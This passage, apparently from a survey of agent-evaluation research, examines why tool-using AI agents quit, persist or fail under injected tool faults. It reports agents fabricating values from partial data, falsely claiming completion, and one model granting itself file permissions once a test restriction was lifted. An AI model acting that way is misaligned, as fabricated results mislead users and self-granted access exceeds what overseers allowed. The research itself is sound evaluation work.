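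*ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different cause, "strategic defeatism". The benchmark has 47 tasks in simulated applications such as messaging, shopping and flights, with over 300 tools, some of which fail at random. The paper reports that models, especially GPT-5, often treat a temporary error as final and abort the task. GPT-5.1 succeeded on 19% of tasks, compared with 55% for the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, and 94% for human volunteers using the same tools.

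Li and colleagues' description combines two different causes that could each produce the same closing apology. The agent may misjudge a recoverable error as final. But they also write that the model uses its fluency to "rationalize failure", which suggests that the stated reason is an excuse and that the agent would have stopped anyway.

Their counts also suggest that reactions to errors explain only part of GPT-5.1's low score. It made about 2.9 calls per task, compared with about 10.9 for Gemini 3 Flash, and an average of only 0.33 calls per task failed. So at most 33% of its runs included a failed call, but 81% of its runs were unsuccessful. At least 48% of its runs were therefore unsuccessful without any failed call, which is more than half of the unsuccessful runs. Some of those runs may still have ended too early, but not because of a tool error.

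Vasudevan and colleagues argue that agents fail mainly because they don't work out which steps a case requires. Unlike the other explanations, this one is supported by an experiment. When they gave two models a verified sequence of steps at the start, the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 30% to 92% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44% to 97% for Muse Spark 1.2. So both models can usually carry out the steps when given them. In another experiment, the researchers removed delays, unanswered calls and misleading contacts, and neither model's pass rate improved, which suggests that such setbacks were not the main reason these two models failed.

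However, the experiment does not show whether the models were unable to find the route or stopped looking. Gemini 3.7 Flash never reached the action limit, while Muse Spark 1.2 used all 150 actions in a third of its runs. Both improved greatly when given the route, so difficulty finding it does not explain why only Muse Spark kept going to the limit. With the verified route, the agent can also see what remains to be done, which could prevent it from finishing early by mistake.

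### Why the transcripts cannot settle the cause

The bias in the earlier worked example, where the agent mostly abandoned hard tasks, is a problem here too. In BABA-Bench, cases with longer verified routes tend to have lower pass rates (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the runs agents leave unfinished probably come disproportionately from harder cases. In DataClawBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro made 20 requests per question when it answered correctly and 42 when it did not. Harder questions can both take longer and produce more errors, so this difference doesn't show that persistence made it fail.

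Short runs do not necessarily reflect low effort. Zhang and colleagues call GPT-5.4, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5 "disengaged" because they stop early and reach few milestones when they fail. But GLM-5 made about as many requests per failed question as Claude Opus 4.6 (19.1 against 18.9) and reached only 20% of the milestones, against Claude's 45%, so it achieved less per request. GPT-5.4 was the only model run with extended reasoning turned off, so its early stops may partly reflect that setting.

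An agent's own explanation for stopping is also weak evidence. An agent that writes "the database is unavailable, so I cannot continue" might have stopped even if the database had been working. The transcript only records what happened while the database was locked, but an evaluator could fix the database and check whether the agent continues.

### How well labellers agree

Labels that require judgement add another source of error. For BABA-Bench's closing summaries, two reviewers worked without seeing the model, the case or the grade, and other reviewers settled their disagreements. The first two had a Cohen's kappa of 0.48. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

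$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected if each reviewer assigned labels at random, in the same proportions as before. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. If the reviewers had used three labels equally often, for example, they would agree by chance on a third of the summaries, and a kappa of 0.48 would mean that they actually agreed on about 65%. This uncertainty affects the 233 false claims of completion, but not the 744 early finishes, which come from the software's log.

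High agreement can also be uninformative. Wang and Huang had a second person check 24 runs that a script had labeled. For one label, a breakdown in the format of the model's output, the person and the script agreed on 20 runs, or 83%. But the script never applied the label, while the person applied it to four runs. A script that left the label off every run without examining any of them would agree with the person just as often, so kappa is zero.

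Agreement between the judging model and human graders can also vary with the model under test. In iOSWorld, their kappa on whether runs had succeeded was 0.77 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.60 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 0.49 for Gemini 3 Flash, although the last two figures come from only 32 runs each. The pass rate also depends on the choice of judge. Human graders passed 35% of the 128 Claude runs, while GPT-5.4 passed only 20%. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, more of the runs that ended before the limit would have counted as failures, and so as premature stops or giving up.

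### Which runs deserve an experiment

Transcripts reliably record how much budget was left when the agent stopped, which calls failed, and whether the agent had tried the alternatives. Running the same task several times also helps, because one success shows that the model could do the task at least once. GPT-5 at its medium setting solved 69% of MCPMark's tasks in at least one of four runs but only 34% in all four, so it solved about a third of the tasks in some runs and failed them in others.

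In BABA-Bench, the same comparison gives different results for two models. Claude Opus 5 had 26 incomplete runs, and 17 of them were on cases it completed in another run, so its failures were mostly inconsistent. Gemini 3.7 Flash had 87 incomplete runs, and 69 of them were on cases it never completed in three attempts. Three failures do not prove that a model lacks the ability, though, since a model that always stops at the same obstacle would also fail three times. With the verified route, Gemini reached every required outcome in 137 of 141 runs.

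In the sales task, a good run to experiment on would be one where the agent apologized after three "database locked" errors without opening the export and with most of its budget left, especially if it had used the export successfully in another run. If the agent had seen "permission denied" and had no other permitted source, making it continue would mostly test for over-persistence. ImpasseBench defines in advance when stopping is justified, but for most recorded runs the evaluator has to work out from the tools and errors whether anything useful was left to try.

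## Experiments that break tools on purpose

Evaluators can avoid much of that guesswork with fault injection, making a tool fail in a controlled way. They then know what caused the failure and what the agent could have done about it.

### How a fault-injection test works

In the sales task, the evaluator would first confirm that working tools yield the March total. She would then add a layer of software between the agent and the database that answers the first query with "database is locked" and handles later queries by a fixed rule, such as never clearing the lock. Next, she would run a short program that works around the fault as intended, by reading the export in the shared folder, and check that it gets the same total. Finally, she would run the agent many times both with and without the fault.

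Suppose the agent finds the total in 80% of runs with the working database and 45% with the locked one. The lock then lowers its success rate by 35 percentage points. Without the runs on the working database, the evaluator might blame the lock for every failure, even though the agent fails 20% of the time when nothing is wrong.

The check on the recovery path rules out one explanation for those 35 points, that the task had become impossible. The agent may still have misread the error, overlooked the export, failed to understand it, run out of steps or simply stopped. The checking program also had an advantage over the agent because it already knew where the export was.

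In 118 of 2,100 runs in the RetryRealistic experiments, the agent never made the call that the evaluators had chosen to break, so it never encountered the fault. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* counts these runs with the rest, which probably makes the faults look slightly less damaging than they are.

### Five kinds of fault in ToolBench-X

*Beyond Function Calling* applies this method to 1,106 tasks in a benchmark called ToolBench-X. The tasks include adding up the calories in several meals and finding a discount code that several shops accept, and most involve four tools. Language models wrote the tasks and the tools. A program then ran the clean path and the recovery path for each of 1,250 candidate tasks, and 1,142 passed the recovery check. Five reviewers also examined the candidates, and the team repaired or dropped those with problems.

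Each task has one of five kinds of fault. The last column below averages the success rates of the twelve models tested.

| Kind of fault | What it might look like in the sales task | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Specification drift: the tool no longer matches its documentation | The tool returns thousands of dollars, but its description says dollars | 42% |
| Invocation error: a correct call reaches the tool in damaged form | The connecting software drops the month from the query | 26% |
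| Execution failure: the tool receives a valid call and then fails | The query times out | 33% |
| Output drift: the result is right but its format has changed | The total arrives as text, with a currency symbol | 58% |
| Cross-source conflict: sources are incomplete or disagree | The database and the export give different totals | 32% |

The reviewers allowed a fault only where it suited the task, so each row covers a different set of tasks. Some of the gap between 26% and 58% may come from the tasks rather than the faults. Even the best model overall, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved only 51% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 45%, and Kimi-K2.6 came last with 21%.

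Agents rarely quit after their first failed tool call. They retried the same tool next in 44% to 76% of runs, depending on the model, and every model ended the run at that point less than 12% of the time. However, the prompt told them to retry a failed tool or use another one, so agents without that instruction might stop more often.

How often a model retried was also a poor guide to how well it did. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite and GPT-4o both retried often, but GPT-4o solved only 36% of the tasks. *Beyond Function Calling* concludes that success depends on whether the action fits the fault, which is the difference between persistence and adaptive recovery.

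### What the failed runs looked like

The twelve models produced 8,130 failed runs. A set of rules sorted 48.6% of them into "ineffective continuation", in which the agent keeps making calls without recovering, and 26.7% into "early abandonment". In another 13.4% the agent used the tools but did not get the right answer from them, and in 11.3% it used too few of the tools. These proportions varied greatly between models.

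| Model | Tasks solved | Early abandonment, share of failures | Ineffective continuation, share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 51% | 58% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 22% | 63% |
| GLM-5.1 | 42% | 48% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 35% | 43% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 40% | 5% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 10% | 73% |

Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, the most accurate model, has the highest share of early abandonment. It also has the highest count, at 312 runs against 73 for GPT-4o, although it failed less often. If these runs were cases of quitting too soon, the model would be both the best at recovering from faults and the most likely to give up on them.

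That is possible, but there is a simpler explanation in how failures are labeled. The labels depend on whether the final answer is valid, whether the agent used tools after the first error, how many calls it made after that error, and how its total calls compare with the number of tools in the task. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite averaged 0.77 calls per listed tool and GPT-4o averaged 0.95. A model that makes few calls will tend to be labeled as early abandonment when it fails, whatever its reason for stopping.

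The cut-offs, three calls after the error and one call per listed tool, are also medians. If they are the medians of the failed runs, about half of those runs must have at least three calls after the error, so a figure near 50% for ineffective continuation partly results from the choice of cut-offs. The exact split between continuing and abandoning therefore deserves less weight, but the finding that many agents continue without recovering is still credible because they so rarely stopped at the first error.

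### Does a hint supply a diagnosis or a reason to continue?

To find out why agents failed, the researchers ran five models on 200 of the tasks under four conditions. In the baseline, the agent had ten rounds, with at most one action in each. In two other conditions, an agent that failed could try again with either ten extra rounds or a hint about the current problem with the tools. The fourth condition used the original, unbroken tools.

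| Condition | Gain over the baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten extra rounds after a failure | 3.5 to 11.5 |
| A hint after a failure | 25.5 to 35.5 |
| Clean tools | About 35 to 50 |

For GPT-5.4-Mini, these ranges let us calculate how many failures each kind of help rescued. The model solved 52.0% of the tasks with extra rounds and 84.0% with hints. Extra rounds added at least 3.5 points, so its baseline was at most 48.5%. Hints added at most 35.5 points, so its baseline was also at least 48.5%. The baseline was therefore 48.5%, meaning the model failed 103 of the 200 tasks at first. Extra rounds rescued 7 of these failures (7%) and hints rescued 71 (69%), so the measured recovery rate depends heavily on the kind of help given.

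*Beyond Function Calling* concludes that diagnosis is the main bottleneck, because agents can often recover once they know what is wrong. The experiment shows that most of these failures were not due to a lack of skill in carrying out the recovery. It also controls for some effects of a second chance, because the prompt in the extra-rounds condition told the agent that its previous attempt had failed and that it should call the tools again. An agent that had wrongly believed it was finished therefore learned in both conditions that it was not.

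But a hint about the fault can also suggest that success is possible. An agent that reads "the database is temporarily locked" learns both the cause of the error and that another attempt may work. In the stopping rule $pV > c$, the hint raises $p$. It would therefore also help an agent that had correctly identified the lock but thought it would last all day, even though that agent had misjudged the odds of success and not the kind of fault.

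The hints may also have contained more than a diagnosis. The instructions for writing them allowed information that would help agents recover, as long as it did not reveal the answer. Another prompt instructed agents to reuse verified values exactly "unless a hint explicitly requires normalization", which suggests that some hints included instructions for handling the data.

A third difference is that the prompt allowed agents without hints at most one unguided retry per failed tool. This limit presumably applied to the agents with extra rounds, since they had no hints. If a tool needed three calls to recover, ten more rounds would have done little to help an agent that obeyed the prompt. The small gain from extra rounds is therefore weak evidence that more persistence would not help.

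Encouragement probably does not explain the whole effect. Hints rescued 69% of GPT-5.4-Mini's failures, while early abandonment made up only about 27% of failures across the twelve models in the full benchmark. In many of the rescued runs, the agent had probably kept going in the wrong direction and needed information more than a reason to continue. Giving agents only the message "this task can still be completed with the available tools" would show how much of the gain comes from knowing that success is possible.

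### Fixing in advance whether to retry, switch or stop

Many fault-injection tests make tools fail at random, so an agent's score depends on luck as well as its decisions. If two agents each retry a query once and the fault clears for only one of them, they get different scores for the same behaviour. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by specifying the right kind of response before the run begins.

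Their software adds faults to existing benchmarks, mostly of customer-service tasks, and assigns each run to one of three scenarios. In the first, the original route remains open and retrying can work. In the second, the software blocks one tool for the whole run, so the agent has to switch to an equivalent one. In the third, it blocks every workable route, and the agent should stop and hand the problem to a person. Calls to unblocked tools can still go wrong at random, but never more than twice in a row for the same tool.

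Seven models each attempted ten sets of tasks. Tool faults lowered success in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 points. The exception was Qwen3-8B, which rose 6 points on a set of 50 airline tasks, a change small enough to be chance. Some strong models also had large drops. GLM-4.7 solved 89.5% of one set of telecom tasks without faults and 68.4% with them.

The size of the drop depends on how often the tools fail. In the main tests, a call to an unblocked tool normally had a 60% chance of going through cleanly. The smallest model tested, Qwen3-4B, solved 21.6% of a set of retail tasks at that rate and 53.2% of the same tasks when 95% of calls were clean. A figure for "robustness to tool failure" is hard to interpret without the failure rate. Chen and colleagues describe their default setting as a severe stress test, not an estimate of how often real services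 fail.

They used the third scenario for training but did not score it, because the original benchmarks give no credit for stopping on an impossible task. The published scores therefore reward agents for retrying and switching, but do not penalize them for persisting too long.

### Visible and hidden faults

ToolMaze, the benchmark in *When Tools Fail*, gives credit for stopping. It has 400 base tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Faults are either visible or hidden, and either temporary or permanent. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of the four combinations. A hidden fault returns correctly formatted data that makes no sense, such as a negative number of items in stock. A temporary fault affects only the first call, so a single retry is enough.

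The software applies the fault to whichever of several equivalent tools the agent calls first and leaves the others working. The agent therefore cannot avoid the fault by chance, and it still has a working substitute if the task includes one. A quarter of the tasks have no substitute, and in those the right response to a permanent fault is to stop and report it.

The benchmark's recovery rate is the share of runs with a fault where the agent responded in a valid way, which could mean retrying, finding another route or stopping, depending on the case. Nine models averaged the following rates when the prompt warned them that tools might fail.

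| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Visible error | 81% | 38% |
| Hidden error | 28% | 18% |

Hidden faults were much harder, even when repeating the call once would have fixed them. An agent that accepts a negative stock count has not detected the failure, so being more willing to persist after failures would not help it.

Visible temporary faults are more informative about quitting. Without the warning in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when the tools worked but 49% when one call returned a temporary error. The agent only had to repeat the call to recover, and the warning removed nearly all of the drop, so the difficulty of recovering is a poor explanation for it.

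A single recovery rate also combines opposite skills, since an agent that stops at every permanent error would be right on tasks with no substitute and wrong on the others. Averaged over all four kinds of fault, models recovered best on tasks with a simple substitute and less well on tasks with none, which suggests that they find it easier to replace a broken tool than to cope when no substitute exists.

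### Finding a backup plan

In ToolMaze, the equivalent tools are part of a small set, but *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) made agents search for them. It turned database queries into 4,450 functions with uninformative names such as "function_987" and used 830 questions, each of which could be answered in at least two ways using different functions. When an agent first tried a function that would have helped answer the question, the software disabled that function and returned a message to try a different one.

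| Model | Correct without faults | Correct with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71% | 41% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42% | 23% |

These models are old, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents, but the design is still useful. The error message was very clear, so misreading it is unlikely to have caused the drop. The backup plans were not generally harder to carry out either. Plans that needed several calls succeeded about as often as plans that needed only one, or more often.

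Most of the failures came from the search. In 53% to 66% of each model's failed runs, the functions it needed never appeared in its search results. In another 12% to 26%, the functions appeared but the agent never used them. Wang and colleagues also gave agents short lists of functions so they didn't need to search. When the list contained only the three relevant functions, the faults reduced Qwen 2.5's accuracy only slightly.

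This looks like a limit of ability, since the agents could use a backup once they saw it. But an agent that quits after one search also never sees the right function. To tell the two apart, an evaluator would need to know how many searches the agent made and whether a few more would have found the function.

In another test, the researchers removed every useful function, which made the questions impossible. Llama 3.3 gave up before its turns ran out more often than Qwen 2.5, which usually kept trying. Qwen's extra persistence gave it no advantage on the solvable questions, where it lost 45% of its original accuracy to faults, compared with 39% for Llama 3.3. Two models are too few to show a pattern, but the result fits the view that persistence helps only when an agent can find something better to try.

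### When agents answer anyway

An agent that cannot get the data it needs may still produce an answer. RetryRealistic measures how often this happens, using real files, databases and permissions on a test computer. It has 30 tasks and nine types of fault, and each task has a planned alternative route. The four agents were built on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and each had up to 20 steps per run.

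A judging model compared each final answer with the correct answer. It labeled a run "correct" if the result was right, "fabricated" if the agent stated wrong or unsupported values, and an "honest failure" if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result. Across all runs with faults, 46% were correct, 17% were fabricated and 37% were honest failures, but these rates varied greatly with the type of fault.

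| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool returns only part of the data | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| The database is locked | 55% | 6% | 39% |
| The service requires a login | 33% | 13% | 53% |
| The system denies permission | 7% | 15% | 78% |

In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. The agent calculated a real sum but treated incomplete data as complete, so "fabricated" is a harsh word for its mistake. In 91% of runs where a fault returned partial or garbled data, agents repeated the affected call at most once.

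The three outcomes do not show whether an agent gave up too soon. With the locked database, each retry had a 50% chance of working, yet 39% of runs ended as honest failures. Many of these agents may have given up early, since every task also had another route. But honest failures include runs that ended with no answer, and some of those agents may have used up their 20 steps.

Permission errors illustrate how much the test conditions matter. The researchers normally prevented agents from changing a file's permissions. When they lifted this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's success on these faults rose from 10% to 82%, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose only from 0% to 4%. DeepSeek-V4 evidently had the skill to repair the file, and the rules of the test had kept it from doing so. (In a real company, an agent that meets a permission error often should not grant itself access, so the lower score may reflect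 the better behaviour.)

Comparing types of fault has a weakness because different faults affect different tools and tasks. In a cleaner experiment, the researchers broke the same call in the same task and changed only what the tool returned.

| What the broken tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| An empty result | 56% | 20% | 25% |
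| A message that the data was unavailable | 61% | 16% | 24% |

Agents fabricated answers roughly twice as often with partial data as with an open denial, but the rate of honest failure barely changed. The main effect of the open denial was that more agents found the right answer by another route instead of reporting a wrong one. The 78% rate of honest failure for permission errors is therefore probably due more to how hard those errors were to get around than to how visible they were.

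Agents that retried more also fabricated less. With lasting faults that produced visible errors, 21% of runs with at most one retry ended in fabrication, compared with 7% of runs with three or more. Retrying may not have caused the difference, since some faults may both prompt more retries and leave agents with less material for a false answer. Only 11% of the runs with many retries were correct. Asking agents to report unavailable data and never invent values lowered fabrication from 17% to 14% overall, but did not reduce it for partial data, where the agent had not noticed that anything was missing.

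### Whether the agent had seen the evidence

An agent can fairly be said to have ignored signs of a problem only if the signs appeared before it used the data. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,191 runs of retail and airline tasks. One fault it introduced makes a tool report that it has changed a flight booking when it has not. The agent can discover this by reading the booking again, and the researchers checked in advance that it could do so before relying on the false report.

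In 44 runs, the agent relied on false information and also saw evidence against it at some point. The evidence came before the agent first used the false information in only 17 of these runs. In the other 27, it came later, for example when the agent told the customer that the flight had changed and only then looked at the booking. A score that combined all 44 would overstate how often agents disregard evidence they have already seen.

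The same distinction applies to stopping. An agent that lists the shared folder, sees the March export and then stops with an apology has turned down a route it knew about, while one that never lists the folder has failed to look for a route. A benchmark that checks only whether a route exists would not distinguish between the two runs.

### Which measures judges agree about

RetryRealistic also tested how consistently language models judge these runs. Two models sorted 216 runs into types of behaviour, such as retry loops, drifting from the goal and fabrication. They chose the same type in 67% of runs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.58. When they compared the final answers with the truth, they agreed on 94%, with a kappa of 0.91.

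*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* recommends the second measure, which is a sensible way to find out whether an answer is right and whether a failure is honest or concealed. But an honest failure could be a justified stop or an early one, and telling them apart requires judging the agent's behaviour, which the two models often disagreed about. Fault injection can reduce the need for that judgement, because the evaluators know which routes were available and the log records which ones the agent tried.

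### What injected faults may miss about real tools

How persistent an agent should be in a benchmark depends on the benchmark's mix of faults, which may differ from that of real tools. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, examined 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes from 1,774 public projects that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. Of the failures they could classify, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% were intermittent, and only 0.75% were brief faults that cleared by themselves. By comparison, half of the faults in ToolMaze are temporary.

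A benchmark with many temporary faults would favour agents that retry, while one based on the failures in these reports would mostly favour agents that switch or stop. However, people seldom report a timeout that is gone a minute later. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that such reports contain too many lasting faults, so the true share of temporary ones is probably higher than 0.75%, but we can't tell from this data how much higher.

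They also tested agents with faults drawn from this mix. More than 90% of runs still finished without a crash or timeout, but the average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The software drew faults at random and most were permanent, so some tasks may have become impossible. The drop in score therefore cannot show how often agents gave up too soon.

Many real faults also lie outside the tool call. In *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), three categories of configuration and settings problems account for about 88% of the faults, often because of a mismatch between a tool's server and the program that connects to it. An agent usually cannot repair these from inside a task, so its best response may be to tell someone. Benchmarks that guarantee a way around every fault leave such cases out. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol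 Servers* (2026), which draws on 833 confirmed faults and a survey of 55 developers, could help evaluators choose more representative faults.

Simulated failures can also make retrying look safer than it is. In Bench2Robust, a call that returns a visible error never changes anything, so an agent can safely repeat it. Chen and colleagues note that they do not simulate requests that fail after taking partial effect. An agent could therefore score well by retrying every failed call, even though doing so with real services risks double payments.

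## Experiments that change the prompt or the error message but not the model

Fault injection changes the tools, but evaluators can also change only the text that the model reads. Suppose an agent in the sales task apologizes after a "database is locked" error in 80 of 100 runs. The evaluator moves the error text to another place in the conversation, and the agent now retries and finds the March total in 95 of 100 runs. The model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, are the same in both sets of runs. If the change also added no knowledge about the task, the model could already recover, so the earlier failures did not come from a plain lack of ability.

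This inference doesn't rule out other causes of stopping, such as misreading the error or misjudging the odds of success. If no wording helps, the model may lack the ability, or the evaluator may not have found the right wording.

### When a new prompt adds knowledge

Many prompt changes do add knowledge, as the hints in the ToolBench-X experiment did.

One way to check whether a retry prompt helps only with recovery is to give it to the agent from the start, before anything has failed. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) did this with agents that act by writing programs, using a retry prompt for the first attempt on 700 new scenes. First-attempt success rose from 19.3% to 36.9%, so the prompt helped in ways unrelated to recovering from an error. It combined advice on the task with a changed instruction for writing the program, and the experiment doesn't separate their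 effects. An evaluator who had used the prompt only after failures could have credited the whole gain to renewed effort.

### Moving the error without explaining it

Woo and colleagues designed their first study to separate the effect of where an error appears in the conversation from the effect of advice about it. Each message a model reads is labeled by source, such as the user, the model or a tool, and an error normally arrives in a tool message. Woo and colleagues wrote 60 scenarios with six read-only tools, such as flight status and parcel tracking, and gave each one a temporary, a correctable and a permanent error.

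They then made two changes, separately and together. The first replaced the failed call and its result with a note at the end of the user's request. The note was labeled as coming from the tool runtime and listed the call, its arguments and the error text, all of which the model would have seen anyway. The second added a sentence of guidance that named the right action. For a temporary error, it read: "This is a temporary failure. Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." A correct response with guidance shows that the model can follow advice, but not that it could have diagnosed the error by itself.

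| Model | Repeats the call after a temporary error: ordinary delivery | Same, guidance in the tool message | Same, note without guidance | Stops after a permanent error: ordinary delivery | Same, note without guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 43% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98% | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 23% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
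| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under ordinary delivery, five of the six models repeated a temporarily failed call in at most 37% of cases. With the note and no guidance, the same five repeated the call in at least 95% of cases. The rate also rose in two larger models, from 32% to 92% for Qwen3-32B and from 42% to 97% for Qwen2.5-32B.

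These figures cover only the next action, and a model that did not repeat the call may have tried a different one instead of giving up. Woo and colleagues also let each conversation run for up to five turns. In these conversations, Qwen3-8B completed none of the tasks with temporary errors under ordinary delivery and 92% with both the note and the guidance.

Qwen3-8B's results also suggest that a missing diagnosis was not its main problem. Stating in the tool message that a retry should work raised its repeat rate only from 0% to 8%, while moving the error without that statement raised it to 100%. Guidance in the tool message did raise its rate of fixing correctable errors from 2% to 100%, so the model can follow advice placed there, and its difficulty seems specific to repeating an identical call.

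The last two columns of the table help distinguish a model that reads errors better from one that calls tools more. Under ordinary delivery, Qwen2.5-7B repeated the call after 37% of temporary errors and never kept calling after a permanent one, a gap of 37 points. With the note, it repeated the call after every temporary error but also kept calling after 70% of permanent ones, so the gap shrank to 30 points. The note made this model more persistent but no better at choosing when to persist. For Gemma 4 12B, the gap grew from 12 points to 95, so the model could distinguish the two kinds of error without advice.

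These jumps may overstate how much the models' probabilities changed. Woo and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token, so their results show which action was more likely but not by how much. If retrying goes from slightly less likely than apologizing to slightly more likely, a model can switch from never retrying to always retrying. With ordinary random sampling, the same change might move the retry rate only from 45% to 55%.

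### Keeping the failed call and adding a new turn

Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem. It kept calling tools after 98% of permanent errors when they were delivered in the ordinary way, and after all of them with the note, even when the note included guidance to stop. Woo and colleagues tried stronger wording, including "Do not call any tool again", but the model didn't stop in any of 60 cases. When they left the failed call in place and added a new user message after it, the model stopped in 59 of 60.

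They therefore ran a second study comparing five ways of delivering the same failure, using 60 new scenarios and models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

| Delivery | Failed call and its result | Where the added text goes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Kept | No added text |
| Guidance only | Kept | End of the tool message |
| Note replaces the exchange | Removed | End of the user's request |
| Note in a new turn | Kept | New user message after the failure |
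| Note in a new turn, exchange removed | Removed | New user message after the request |

The last three use the same note and guidance, but Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly after 95% of permanent errors under ordinary delivery, 2% when the note replaced the failed exchange, and 100% when the exchange stayed and the note came in a new turn. A new turn alone was not enough for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which never stopped when the failed exchange was missing.

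On average, keeping the exchange and adding a new turn worked better than replacing the exchange, by 3.9 points among the smaller models and 5.3 points among the larger ones. Almost all of this advantage came from these two Llama models. Without them, the differences were −0.1 and −0.2 points. With the new turn, Qwen2.5-7B did 2.8 points worse, and Llama-3.1-8B repeated temporarily failed calls in 82% of cases instead of 100%.

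The effect is also less clear-cut in real work than in short synthetic conversations. Woo and colleagues inserted errors at 30 places in recorded sessions of a coding agent, Qwen Code, and tested one model from each size group. The note in a new turn raised the rate of correct next actions by 34 percentage points for both models, but only to 56% and 58%. The result depends on only six sessions, since many of the errors were inserted into the same ones.

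### From the next action to the finished task

A better next action matters only if the agent then finishes the task. Woo and colleagues built a recovery layer into the software that runs the model. It detects failed calls from markers and standard error phrases, guesses the kind of error, and adds the note and guidance in a new user turn. If it can't identify the kind of error, it adds nothing.

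On ToolMaze, the benchmark of visible and hidden tool faults, turning the layer on raised the pass rate for visible faults by 14.2 points for three smaller models and by 10.5 points for two larger ones. Qwen3-8B's pass rate on temporary faults rose from 3% to 43%. Together, the three smaller models passed 61% of tasks with no fault, 2.7% with a temporary fault, and 28.3% with a temporary fault and the layer on. The layer therefore recovered a little under half of the drop caused by the fault, without changing the models or tools.

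This gain reflects both the new position and the guidance, so it is weaker evidence about ability than the note alone. Accurate information about the fault clearly matters too. A program that was given the exact fault the evaluators had injected did 17 to 19 points better than the layer, even though it put its guidance in the tool message, usually the weaker position. The layer's rules gave the correct guidance for only 30% of ToolMaze's visible errors.

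The layer made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet, a set of 24 multi-turn tasks. Scores changed by −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones. The program with exact knowledge of the faults did no better, so poor detection cannot be the whole reason. Woo and colleagues point out that the layer affects one step, while the score depends on the state at the end of the task.

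In a small test with the coding agent, the layer helped most when stopping was the right response. When a data service refused access, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the layer, after one request each, and in 7 of 12 without it. When the failure was temporary, Qwen3-32B passed all six tasks with the layer and three without it, while Qwen3-8B passed two with it and three without it. A one-task difference is too small to interpret, but Qwen3-8B's large gain on ToolMaze did not appear in this test.

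### Telling the agent to keep going

Developers more often try to fix early stopping by telling the model to persist. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, an April 2025 guide by Noah MacCallum and Julian Lee, recommends asking the model to "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved". OpenAI reports that its prompt reminders raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, "by close to 20%". It does not say whether that means percentage points or a relative increase.

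The gain came from three reminders together, which told the model to persist, to look things up with its tools instead of guessing, and to plan before each call. OpenAI separately reports a 4% gain from explicit planning, so planning probably accounts for only part of the total. But the reminder to use tools could help even an agent that never quits early, and OpenAI gives no figure for the persistence reminder alone.

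OpenAI's full sample prompt for the benchmark mixes in other interventions. It states that the problem can definitely be solved without the internet, which raises the agent's estimate of its chances of success. It also tells the model to make any tool call it announces, which addresses accidental stops.

Guides for newer models still include such instructions but give no measured effects for them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* notes that GPT-6 Astra may stop to ask a question when the user expects it to make a reasonable assumption, and suggests telling it to "persist until the user's intended goal is complete". Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says that, in rare cases deep into long sessions, the model announces a tool call without making it or asks for permission it does not need. According to Anthropic, replying "continue" is enough to get the model to proceed. That reply adds almost no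 information about the task, so the model was evidently able to take the next step in those cases.

A Google template for Gemini models, reproduced by Agentpedia, tells the agent not to give up until it has exhausted its reasoning, to retry after temporary errors, and to change its approach after other errors. If an agent improved with this template, it might have become more persistent or just followed the rule for responding to each type of error.

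Comparisons can also go wrong because the harness may already contain instructions to keep trying. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark that runs agents in several harnesses, found that OpenClaw's default prompt encourages agents to try another source after weak results, and that Hermes has its own guidance to continue working. Hermes's default prompt also described an agent that runs commands, which led models to call a terminal tool that did not exist in the test. Those calls failed and ended the attempt. The researchers replaced that description, and such a change can raise scores without affecting persistence.

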